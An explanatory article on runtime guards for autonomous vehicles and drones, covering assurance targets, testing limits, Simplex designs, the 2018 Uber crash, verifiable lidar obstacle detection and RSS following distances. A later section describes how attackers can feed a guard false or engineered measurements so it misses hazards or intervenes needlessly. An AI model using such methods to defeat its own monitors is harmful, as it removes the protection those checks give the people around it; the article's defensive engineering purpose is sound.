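# Guards for autonomous systems: simple assured models and the cost of false alarms

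## What a guard is and why engineers use one

A guard is a separate component that checks what an autonomous system is about to do and overrides it if the action looks unsafe. Railways and nuclear plants had similar devices long before artificial intelligence became a concern. Guards matter more now because machine learning steers cars and flies drones, and engineers have no accepted way to show that a large neural network will almost never do something dangerous. One answer is to leave the network unproven and add a simple guard that can stop it.

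A self-driving car approaches a cardboard box on the road. Its AI recognises the box, correctly calculates that the car can drive over it without harm, and maintains speed. The car also has an automatic emergency brake, which consists of little more than a radar and some rules about stopping distance. The radar detects an obstruction that is too close under those rules, so the brake stops the car. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses a version of this example, which illustrates most of the difficulties with guards.

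The AI is the *primary system*, the capable component that does the task. The brake is the *guard*, which other writers call a monitor, a checker, a safety filter or runtime assurance. Both need a model of the world, which Bloomfield and Rushby divide into two parts. A *local model* holds what is around the car at this moment, such as the road layout and the positions of nearby objects. A *domain model* holds the rules for projecting the local model forward, covering braking, tyre friction and human reaction time. The primary system's local model contains a cardboard box, while the guard's contains only an obstruction of unknown type.

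Engineers deliberately keep the guard crude so that they can examine it thoroughly enough to *assure* it. An assured component comes with evidence and argument that justify a stated bound on how often it fails, such as once in a million demands. Bloomfield and Rushby loosely call assurance weak at around one failure in a thousand, modest at one in a million and strong at one in a billion. A simple model has to leave things out, so designers make it *conservative*, meaning that it errs towards calling a situation unsafe. For example, if the radar cannot distinguish a box from a boulder, the guard brakes for both.

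A *demand* is a situation in which harm will follow unless the guard acts. If the box had contained a concrete block, the car would have faced a demand and braking would have been right. If the guard does nothing on a demand, that is a *missed hazard*. If it intervenes when there is no demand, as with the empty box, that is a *false alarm*. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) calls these Type 1 and Type 2 failures, or failures of omission and commission. (Statistics numbers them the other way round.) A false alarm can come from a faulty input, such as a sensor that registers an object where there is none. It can also come from a guard that is working correctly but has a conservative model, as with the box.

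When the guard overrides the primary system, a simpler behaviour called the *fallback* takes over, which here is braking to a stop. The *availability cost* is the useful operation lost when the guard rejects safe behaviour, and it is larger than a count of false alarms would suggest. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a well-designed primary system has to allow for how easily the brake is triggered. If it calculates that a safe and optimal manoeuvre would probably set off the brake, it may choose a worse one, and this loss occurs without any alarm.

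An *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions for which engineers designed a system, such as freeways or slow traffic. A *micro-ODD* is a much narrower set matched to a single guard. Bloomfield and Rushby note in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that strong assurance for an emergency brake is feasible within a micro-ODD such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". Outside those conditions, the same brake may well stop the car unnecessarily.

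### Why testing is not enough

Engineers use a guard because the required failure rate can be too low to establish by testing the AI alone. Testing alone would be simpler, and it can work for modest targets. But aviation rules, for example, require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the combined operating life of all aircraft of a given type. For a modern type, that is between 100 million and a billion flights. With an average flight of about 90 minutes, the requirement works out to roughly one failure in a billion hours.

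Cars may need a similar level of safety. The United States has about 40,000 road deaths a year and a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, or about three per ten million hours at an average of 30 miles an hour. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept driverless cars that were only ten times safer than that. They think a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers is plausible, which would make cars at least as safe as commercial aircraft.

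How long would a test have to run to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours? Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out the answer. Suppose failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and the system has run for t₀ hours without one. An observer who began with no opinion about the rate should then put the probability of a further t hours without failure at

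t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so n hours without failure give only roughly even odds of another n. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, someone must first observe that many, which takes about 115,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need more than a century without a single failure.

The assumption easiest to dispute is that the observer starts with no opinion. Littlewood and Strigini's general formula is ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ, where a and b represent the observer's prior beliefs. Someone with good prior reasons for confidence can conclude much more from the same test. Aircraft certification relies on this. Engineers study the design and its construction until they are, say, 95% confident that the software contains no faults at all. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, with this confidence, n hours without failure make another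 10n likely. If a new fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing without failure are enough to start flying, and the first year's record then supports the second year.

But the prior belief needs justification, and testing provides little of it. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before starting. With conventional software, that belief comes from knowing how the program works. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and nobody can tell from its weights why it should behave well on the next case, so assessors lack the usual source of prior confidence where the target is most severe.

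A computer can simulate a great many hours of driving in a night. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. But such tests leave doubt about whether the test harness reproduces the real environment and whether the oracle, the part that judges whether each test passed, is correct. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the basic limit still held, though where it falls differs from system to system.

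### What a simple guard adds

A guard helps because its designers can make it simple enough to analyze in ways that don't work for a neural network. A second, less obvious reason is probabilistic. Littlewood and Rushby developed it from work one of them did in the early 1990s on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

Sizewell B has two systems that can each shut the reactor down alone. The primary protection system runs on about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. Two complex systems that each fail on one demand in a thousand will fail together more often than the one in a million found by multiplying, because some demands are intrinsically harder than others, and a demand that causes one system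 to fail is more likely than average to cause the other to fail.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by considering instead the probability, p_B, that the simple system contains any fault at all. Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a randomly chosen demand. Whether the simple system contains a fault has no bearing on whether the complex one fails on that demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied, and the chance that both systems fail is at most p_A × p_B. This bound holds even if a simple system with any fault fails every time the complex one does.

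If each probability is one in a thousand, their product is one in a million. Littlewood and Rushby then add one in 100,000 for causes that could disable both systems together, such as a mistaken requirement. This makes up most of the total, which is about 1.1 in 100,000. That total is per demand, whereas the aircraft target of one in a billion is per hour, so the two can't be compared directly. If demands arose once in 10,000 hours, the failure rate would be about 1.1 in a billion hours. A well-behaved plant therefore still matters a great deal, because it makes demands rare.

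The estimate of p_B depends on expert judgement about proofs, tests and the tools used for them, so it is only as good as that judgement. It covers only missed hazards. Either system can shut the reactor down by itself, so the second system adds another source of false alarms.

### Two views of where to put the trust

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two schools of thought about AI in critical systems, which they call *dependability* and *trustworthiness*. Engineers who take the dependability view place as little trust as possible in learned components and guard them from outside. Those who take the trustworthiness view seek assurance in the components themselves, through careful training, fine-tuning, internal restrictions and automated examination.

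Much of the case for dependability repeats the testing argument that strong assurance requires understanding, and engineers don't understand learned components well enough. Engineers can also verify a guard without considering how the primary system works, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. The verification gets no harder as the primary system grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat it after an update. This saves a lot of work when the primary system is a neural network that its makers retrain every few months.

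The case for trustworthiness starts from the limits of a simple guard. Forward collisions are only one kind of accident, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. With better perception, a system could detect more hazards, detect them sooner and respond less violently, but at present that requires machine learning. Research on making machine learning reliable is necessary, if only because a guard that has to recognise pedestrians will probably need it too. There has been some progress, including formal proofs about small networks, but when Bloomfield and Rushby revised their report in June 2025, the techniques that guarantee stable interpretations of sensor data had not scaled to anything like a self-driving car's object detector.

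This account of the trustworthiness view comes from people who say they mostly don't share it and who invite others to write the complementary study. They also insist that the two views are ends of a spectrum, and that a system's place on it depends on how much its safety argument relies on the AI behaving well. Layered designs fall in the middle. In these, a guard may use some machine learning while a simpler guard monitors it, and the last guard in the chain is conventional and assured.

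Bloomfield and Rushby take a harder line in their later writing. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) advises engineers to stop pursuing "safe AI" and to work on "safe use of AI" instead, and it calls the alignment of opaque systems an intractable problem. The testing argument does not justify going that far. It shows that no feasible amount of testing will demonstrate one failure in a billion hours for a component nobody understands, but work on that component can still improve safety. By the Sizewell arithmetic, a better primary system causes fewer demands on the guard, which directly lowers the accident rate. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves call such improvements welcome and necessary, but insufficient.

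### From interlocks to runtime assurance

Engineers used this idea long before they used software. Railways needed signalling procedures to keep two trains off the same stretch of track, and engineers gradually automated these procedures, first with interlocks, which block unsafe combinations of settings, and eventually with computers. Nuclear plants separate the shutdown system from the controls that run the plant, and some designs add further layers. Littlewood and Rushby find the same pattern in military aircraft that carry a limited "get you home" system, and in heart pacemakers with a simple hardware core that backs up more elaborate firmware.

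Computer scientists later gave the pattern a general form. A 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues proposed the name "Simplex architecture" for a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Lui Sha of the University of Illinois summed up the idea in the title of a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, Sha's student Crenshaw (2008) described the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

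Sha illustrates the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose programmers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A verified check then goes through the output once to see that it is in order. If the output is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The list is sorted correctly whatever the fast program does, and the arrangement would work just as well if a person did the fast sorting.

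The sorting example makes guards look somewhat better than they are in physical control, because a program can check quickly and exactly whether a list is in order, and so never rejects a correct result. In physical control, as Sha acknowledges, it may be impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct. The guard instead checks whether the command would leave the system in a state that the simple controller can still handle. It rejects any command that might not, including some that would have turned out fine, and this conservatism reduces availability. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. According to Sha, the sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range where the older laws can hold it stable.

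Aerospace engineers now mostly call the use of a guard "run time assurance". In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the term from a 2013 study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory to the first industry standard, which ASTM published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents run time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that engineers cannot certify by the traditional route. The primary system can also be a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of the device that pulls an F-16 out of a dive when its pilot has passed out.

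Hobbs and colleagues caution that the guarantees hold only for the model and no longer apply if the real system differs significantly from it. They also caution that a guard is meant to add confidence, so engineers still need some confidence in the primary system itself.

Even where the model holds, the guarantee ensures that the guard will act when it must but doesn't limit how often it will act unnecessarily. An emergency brake may activate for a harmless object, or for a real hazard that the primary system was already about to steer around. It may also brake hard where a slight, earlier reduction in speed would have been enough, and a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that in autonomous systems, guards on simple assured models "may be safe but disruptive". They say they are torn between guards that engineers could assure, but whose interventions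 may be too crude for people to tolerate, and guards that people might accept but nobody can assure, because they depend on machine learning to perceive the road.

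## Choosing the hazards the guard covers and the information it relies on

A guard prevents only the harms its designers thought of, so they start by listing what could go wrong. To safety engineers, a *hazard* is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm, and *hazard analysis* is the search for hazards. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model safety arguments for autonomous systems for the UK's defence research laboratory, cover hazard analysis before the guard. In one established method, engineers take each output of a system and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even the best methods are imperfect. Engineers have little experience with systems that do new things, so they also need prototypes and simulations.

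The list of hazards for a self-driving car is long, and some don't involve a collision. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders. An emergency brake doesn't prevent this, and a guard could make the obstruction worse by stopping the car.

A long list of hazards may matter less than it seems to. Many different circumstances lead to accidents, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve, so a guard may not need to know how the danger arose. Bloomfield and Rushby take this argument seriously, provided that someone can show that the guard will always choose the right response. However, having so few options simplifies the response much more than the detection, because a guard that can only brake still has to detect a truck coming from the side.

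For each hazard on the list, then, designers have to ask whether a guard could detect it from information that is itself assured.

### Assured and unassured guards

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system *assuredly guarded* if engineers can assure its guard by conventional means, which requires that the guard use no machine learning, either to perceive its surroundings or to act. If the guard depends on machine learning, usually for perception, the system is *unassuredly guarded*. Checking an action is comparatively easy, because a conventional program can use the physics of braking to work out whether a planned manoeuvre would make the car hit anything in its local model. But if a pedestrian is missing from the local model, a manoeuvre that would hit the pedestrian passes the check. The local model is harder to check because the system has no independent knowledge of the world to compare it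 with.

This problem does not arise for a drone that has to stay within a fixed volume of airspace, or *geofence*. Its guard needs to know the drone's position and the boundary. A conventional navigation system supplies the position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone is about to leave. The AI that flies the drone can be completely opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers can put many robots in similar "virtual cages".

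The geofence covers one hazard, the drone leaving its permitted volume. The drone can still injure a person inside that volume, so somebody else has to make sure that nothing there can come to harm.

A car among pedestrians has no such boundary. Its guard needs the positions of other people and vehicles, and preferably some prediction of where they will go next. Conventional sensors can provide some of this information. An emergency brake, for example, uses radar to detect an obstruction ahead. But engineers currently need machine learning to distinguish a pedestrian who is about to step off the kerb from one who is waiting for a bus.

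### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At about 45 mph, the car was then roughly 110 metres from her.

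The system had a sensible rule to change its plan or take avoiding action if an object's predicted path crossed the car's, but its predictions were flawed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the system assigned goals to objects according to their classification. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, but it gave no goal to an object of unknown type, labelled "other", and treated it as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier movements to predict its path, and so lost the evidence that the woman was moving across the road.

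| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, and not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, and not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
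| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, and not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, and partly in the car's way |

A perfectly verified guard that checked the car's plan against these predictions would have found no conflict until 1.5 seconds before impact. At 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking the system would apply, a car travelling at 45 mph stops in about 29 metres, or a little over 40 if the braking builds up only as fast as the system allowed. The car had about 50 metres left at 2.6 seconds before impact, but less than 30 at 1.5 seconds.

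When the car's system detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second while it verified the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because the experimental system might detect hazards that did not exist and make extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system determined that it could not avoid a collision. Its design did not allow emergency braking solely to make a crash less severe and relied on the operator instead. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

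The Volvo also had an independent guard, its factory-installed automatic emergency brake. The brake could not intervene because it was designed to switch off while Uber's system was being tested.

The NTSB found that inadequate safety risk assessment and poor oversight of operators at Uber contributed to the crash. Fortune (2019) quoted its finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A guard built from the same hazard analysis would probably have had the same gap. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the car combined its sensors by a particularly poor method, and that developers now use better methods but nobody knows how to assure those either.

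### Four ways to arrange a guard

Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements of a primary system and its guards. Four of the simpler ones differ mainly in whether they include a guard and where the guard gets its local model.

Without a guard, safety depends entirely on the AI. Its makers can report a good test record, and the system may well behave safely, but they cannot justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

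An independent assured guard supports a much stronger claim, because engineers can bound the risk from the hazards it covers without understanding the AI. If the evidence for the guard is strong enough, they can also use the multiplication from Sizewell B. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such a guard viable for a geofenced vehicle. For a self-driving car, they want careful justification of which hazards the guard covers and whether its interventions would be acceptable, because without machine learning the guard has only crude information about the road.

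An action guard that shares the primary system's local model can catch bad plans. REDriver, for example, checks a self-driving car's intended path against Chinese traffic law. Engineers can verify that such a guard applies its rules correctly, so they can claim that the car will not break the rules as long as the local model is right. If perception misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, even a perfect action guard catches none of those misses. However, the guard should cause fewer false alarms because it uses the same information about the road as the primary system. If the primary system has correctly identified an empty cardboard box, the guard has that information too.

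An action guard can also have its own learned perception, built differently from the primary's. A pedestrian whom one system misses may then appear in the other's local model. But engineers can't multiply the two miss rates to find how often both will miss, because some scenes, like some demands at Sizewell B, are difficult for any system. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under the wheels of a self-driving taxi, and they doubt that any test set would have included such a case. Showing that two systems fail independently would also take as infeasible an amount of testing as showing that one system is safe. They therefore judge that this arrangement is no more assurable than a shared local model, even though it is probably safer in practice. The two local models will also sometimes disagree, and handling the disagreements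 without false alarms is difficult.

One way to make the second local model more trustworthy is to have it detect objects without distinguishing, for example, bicycles from pedestrians, and surround each object with a generous margin. Bloomfield and Rushby find this intuitively appealing but say that credible assurance would be hard to provide as long as the perception is learned.

### Detecting obstacles without machine learning

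Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, simplified the task until they no longer needed machine learning. Their design extends the Simplex architecture of Lui Sha, who is part of the group. They chose their hazard by looking at fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control. In all four crashes with public investigation reports, including the Uber crash, they found that the system had failed to register an obstacle or had disregarded it. Four is a small number, but the crashes without public reports seemed to them to follow the same pattern.

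They then worked out how little information a guard needs to avoid a collision. It does not need to identify obstacles, because a route that stays out of all occupied space is free of collisions. Height matters only if the car can pass underneath an obstacle. Overestimating the distance to an obstacle can cause a collision, while underestimating it makes the car brake early and lose some time. The designers therefore need a strict limit on overestimates but can tolerate underestimates, which makes the guard conservative.

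For detection they used an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, which works on readings from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The lidar has a vertical stack of lasers at fixed angles, and each sweep produces columns of points. In each column the algorithm starts with the lowest point, which it assumes is on the ground, and moves upwards. For each pair of neighbouring points, it calculates the slope of the line between them:

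α = arctan(Δz / Δx),

where Δz is the difference in height and Δx the difference in horizontal distance. The slope is close to 0° on flat ground and 90° on a vertical surface. If it changes by more than a threshold, which was 10° in the tests, the algorithm marks the point as part of an obstacle.

This rule is simple enough for engineers to prove that it detects certain obstacles. Suppose a vertical obstacle stands on flat ground and at least two beams hit it. The slope is 0° along the ground, some angle α from the last ground point to the first point on the obstacle, and 90° between the two points on the obstacle. The two changes in slope are α and 90° − α. They add up to 90°, so one of them is at least 45°. This is far above the threshold, so the algorithm must detect the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues extend the proof to leaning obstacles, obstacles raised off the ground, sloping roads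 and small errors in the measured distance.

With the lidar on Waymo's self-driving cars, the algorithm is sure to detect obstacles half a metre tall anywhere within the 75-metre range, though at 75 metres they must also be at least about 17 centimetres wide. The main lidar cannot be used for anything closer than 6.7 metres, so other sensors have to cover that zone. Very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can prevent detection, and so can weather. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, so dense fog would reduce a range of 75 metres to less than one metre.

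The car must be able to stop within the guaranteed detection distance, which limits its speed. In the researchers' simulated car, which had a coarser lidar, the limit was 17.71 metres per second (about 40 mph) for an obstacle as tall as the back of a sedan. At that speed the car needs about 21 metres to stop, far less than the lidar's nominal range of 100 metres. The guarantee applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

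#### What the tests measured

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on recordings from Waymo's cars, using 16 clear-weather scenes picked at random from 202. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, of which 7,565 were outside the blind zone and posed a risk of collision. Of these, 7,402 were counted as adequately detected in an automatic comparison, leaving 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and counted none as real misses. In 153 cases, they concluded that the human-made label was larger than the real obstacle or out of place. In the other ten, all involving one vehicle in successive frames, the algorithm had detected the vehicle but split it into pieces.

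This is a good result, but the test is weaker evidence than the proof. The researchers themselves decided which apparent misses to dismiss. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 7,565 detections without a miss would give only even odds of another 7,565 without one. The formula also assumes independent cases, but the same vehicles appear here in frame after frame. The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that filter out noise and group points into objects. Those steps reduce false detections, but no proof so far shows that they never discard a real obstacle.

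The second test was a simulation in which a car approached a stationary vehicle in its lane. The researchers varied the starting speed and distance and made 2,400 runs under three conditions. In the first, the primary system drove alone. In the second, the brakes came on at once, to show the best that braking could achieve. In the third, the researchers deleted the obstacle from the primary system's output and left the guard to respond to it. The guard did exactly as well as immediate braking below 17.71 metres per second, but had more collisions above that speed.

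Neither test measured how often the algorithm reports an obstacle that isn't there. In a separate simulation with an obstacle in the next lane, the guard caused some extra braking, and brief false detections had little effect on the car's speed. That simulation covered one scenario, with a starting speed of 1 metre per second, so it is very weak evidence about highway driving. An earlier paper from the group, *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), leaves reducing the rate of false detections to future work. It also identifies a cause of false alarms that better filtering would not remove. If a guard cannot reliably measure an obstacle's speed, it has to assume a high one, and will then treat some harmless obstacles as threats.

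#### The price of fewer interventions

Perception Simplex limits false alarms in another way. Its guard brakes only if it detects an obstacle that threatens a collision *and* the primary system has not registered that obstacle. The primary system has registered the cardboard box, so the guard does not brake and the car drives over the box.

But the guard then depends on the primary system to respond correctly to every object it has detected. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The guard brakes while the primary system has not detected the deer and releases the brake once it has, even if the car then hits the deer. They justify this by arguing that hitting a deer may be better than swerving into traffic, and that the guard cannot judge which is worse.

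Under the same rule, the guard might not have prevented the Uber crash, which the researchers cite as motivation. Uber's system had registered the pedestrian as an object for more than five seconds but was wrong about where she was going. If that object had counted as detected, a guard of this design would not have braked. A guard that ignored the primary system's list could have braked for her, but it would also brake for harmless objects such as cardboard boxes.

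*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), from the same group, extends the approach to air taxis, which need reliable obstacle detection because they take off and land near homes and workplaces.

### When someone interferes with the inputs

The guarantees so far assume that nobody is trying to fool the sensors. Bansal and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that feed a lidar false returns. Learned perception can also be fooled, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe small stickers that make an image classifier misread a traffic sign. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* argues that a geometric algorithm is at least easier to defend, because people can state its weak points in plain terms such as a minimum height.

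An attacker can use false measurements to hide a real hazard, so the guard fails to act, or to fake one, so it acts needlessly. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) worked out when a guard can still determine whether it should intervene. The paper considers a mobile phone network in which a learned program controls the radio equipment and a guard can hand control to a verified fallback. Many of the guard's measurements come from users' handsets, which an attacker can easily obtain.

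In a simpler case, a guard must shut down a machine above 100 degrees and reads the temperature from two thermometers. One reads 80 and the other 120. If an attacker may control either one, the guard cannot determine which is right. A third thermometer would solve this, because the two uncorrupted readings would agree. In general, if an attacker can corrupt q thermometers, the guard needs at least 2q + 1.

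Al-Eryani proves a broader version of this for measurements that each reveal only part of a system's state. With noise-free measurements, the guard can keep the system safe against an attacker who controls any q channels, while intervening only when necessary, if and only if the channels left after removing any 2q still determine the quantity that safety depends on. If this condition fails, the attacker can make a safe situation and an unsafe one produce identical measurements. A guard that relies on those measurements cannot tell the two apart, however much computing power it has, so it must either interrupt safe operation or miss a hazard. This impossibility result also holds with noisy measurements.

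Designers can still choose which error a guard in that position makes. The guard can consider every state that fits the measurements and intervene if any of them is unsafe. This preserves safety and reduces availability only when the attacker pushes the system close to its limit, but an attacker who can push it that far can trigger the guard at will.

Designers can help a guard tolerate more corrupted channels in two ways. They can have it estimate only the quantity that matters for safety, which is often easier to recover than the full state. In Al-Eryani's example network, this raised the number of corrupted channels the guard could tolerate from one to two or three, depending on how the safety limit was defined. They can also add measurements that an attacker cannot reach. Three such counters, computed inside the base station, raised the number from two to six, which was every untrusted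 channel.

Encryption and authentication don't solve the problem, because an attacker may not need to forge anything. Al-Eryani points out that a handset can deliberately create bad radio conditions and then report them truthfully. Similarly, someone could stop a car that has a conservative brake by putting an empty box in front of it.

If the drone's guard takes its position from a single navigation signal that someone can forge, the guard cannot determine whether the drone is inside the boundary, however carefully engineers have verified the software. The geofence is assured only against the failures its designers considered, which may not include a deliberate attack.

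### Changing the task

Designers who cannot build an assured guard for a task can sometimes change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest doing this early, while engineers are still deciding how the system will operate. In their example, an autonomous shuttle bus needs sophisticated AI perception if it shares its route with cars and pedestrians. Giving the bus a dedicated, isolated track removes that need, and a simple guard can then be enough.

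Less drastic changes can also help. Bansal and colleagues imagine a safety standard that requires self-driving cars to detect everything taller than 10 centimetres, combined with a road rule that every vehicle and structure on the road must be taller than that. Engineers could then calculate the distance at which the lidar is certain to detect such an object, and use it to set the car's maximum speed. The guarantee would depend on the sensor, the speed limit and the road rule together, and would not cover a smaller object that had fallen off a truck.

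These changes all make the vehicle somewhat less useful. A shuttle on its own track cannot take passengers to their doors, and a car that limits its speed to what its lidar can support takes longer to arrive. The changes also move part of the safety case out of the vehicle. The operator of an isolated track has to show that people and animals stay off it, which requires fences and inspections. However, engineers know much better how to assure a fence than a neural network.

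## Calculating the safe limit, and why a simple model makes it too cautious

A guard with good information still needs a limit, the point at which it takes over from the primary system. The guard must reach this limit while it can still prevent the harm. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

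They therefore distinguish two sets of states. A *state* is a list of the numbers that describe a system at one moment, such as the car's speed and its distance from the wall. The *constraint set* contains every state in which the harm has not happened. The *safe set* contains only the states from which the fallback can prevent the harm from then on. The car two feet from the wall is still in the constraint set but has left the safe set. A guard has to act before the system leaves the safe set, because after that the fallback can no longer prevent the harm.

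The safe set is easy to calculate for a car heading towards a wall. A car travelling at v metres per second, with brakes that can slow it at b metres per second squared, needs v² / (2b) metres to stop, so it is in the safe set if the wall is at least that far away. At 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) and a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, the limit is 25 metres. A guard that checks the car ten times a second has to act slightly earlier, because the car travels two metres between checks.

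The safe set depends on the fallback. Stronger brakes or the ability to steer make the set larger. The fallback also has to end in a state where the system can remain. A car can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its fallback might be to circle in clear airspace.

### Why overstating the danger misses nothing

Calculating the limit requires predicting how well the brakes will work and what another driver will do, and nobody can predict either exactly. A simple model deals with this by allowing for more than can really happen. Suppose engineers know only that the brakes slow the car at between 7 and 8 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second, the car will need between 25 and 28.6 metres to stop, so the guard uses 28.6.

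Let R be the set of everything that could really happen next, and M the set of everything the model allows for. Suppose M contains everything in R, and the guard permits an action only if nothing in M is harmful. Then nothing in R is harmful either, so the guard never permits an action that leads to a harm it covers.

But M may contain a harmful outcome when R does not, and the guard then rejects a safe action. If the brakes actually deliver 8 m/s², a car 27 metres from the wall can stop with two metres to spare, but by then the guard has already intervened. Engineers say that M *over-approximates* R. The more it does so, the smaller the calculated safe set and the more safe behaviour the guard rejects.

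The guard's safety depends on M containing R. If the brakes are wet and deliver only 6 m/s², the car needs 33 metres to stop, and a guard that waits until 28.6 metres acts too late. Leaving detail out of a model does not by itself make it conservative, so someone has to check that each simplification errs on the side of caution.

A usable guard has to assume some limit on what others will do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a highway with other cars on all sides. Nothing the car does can guarantee that none of them will swerve into it, and a rule against ever being in that position "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

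### A following distance, term by term

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, proposed a set of such limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. The first of its five rules is not to hit anyone from behind. The formula for this rule gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one it is following.

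The worst case that the formula covers begins when the leader brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can. For a short reaction time the follower has not responded, and it may even be accelerating. Then it brakes, but only as hard as the rule assumes it is sure to manage. The gap has to be large enough that the follower still stops behind the leader:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

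Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b_min is the braking it is sure to achieve, and b_max is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) and the follower's reaction time is half a second. During that time the follower may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, reaching 31.5 metres per second before it brakes. The leader can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The table gives the result for two assumptions about the follower's brakes.

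| Part of the formula | What it measures | Follower brakes at 4 m/s² | Follower brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| vᵣρ | Distance at the original speed during the reaction time | 15.0 m | 15.0 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance from accelerating | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b_min | Follower's braking distance | 124.0 m | 62.0 m |
| − v_f² / 2b_max | Leader's braking distance, which the follower can also use | −56.3 m | −56.3 m |
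| d | Required gap | about 83 m | about 21 m |

The same two cars on the same road therefore need a gap of 83 or 21 metres, depending on one number the designers have to choose.

The proof that the formula works relies on the follower braking less hard than the leader. After the two cars reach equal speeds, the leader is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped, and it is enough to check their final positions. If the follower brakes whenever the gap becomes too small, and does not drive off again until the gap is safe, it never hits the leader. *Slow Down Move Over* (2023) reports proofs, made with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that the rule for this direction of travel is safe and optimal.

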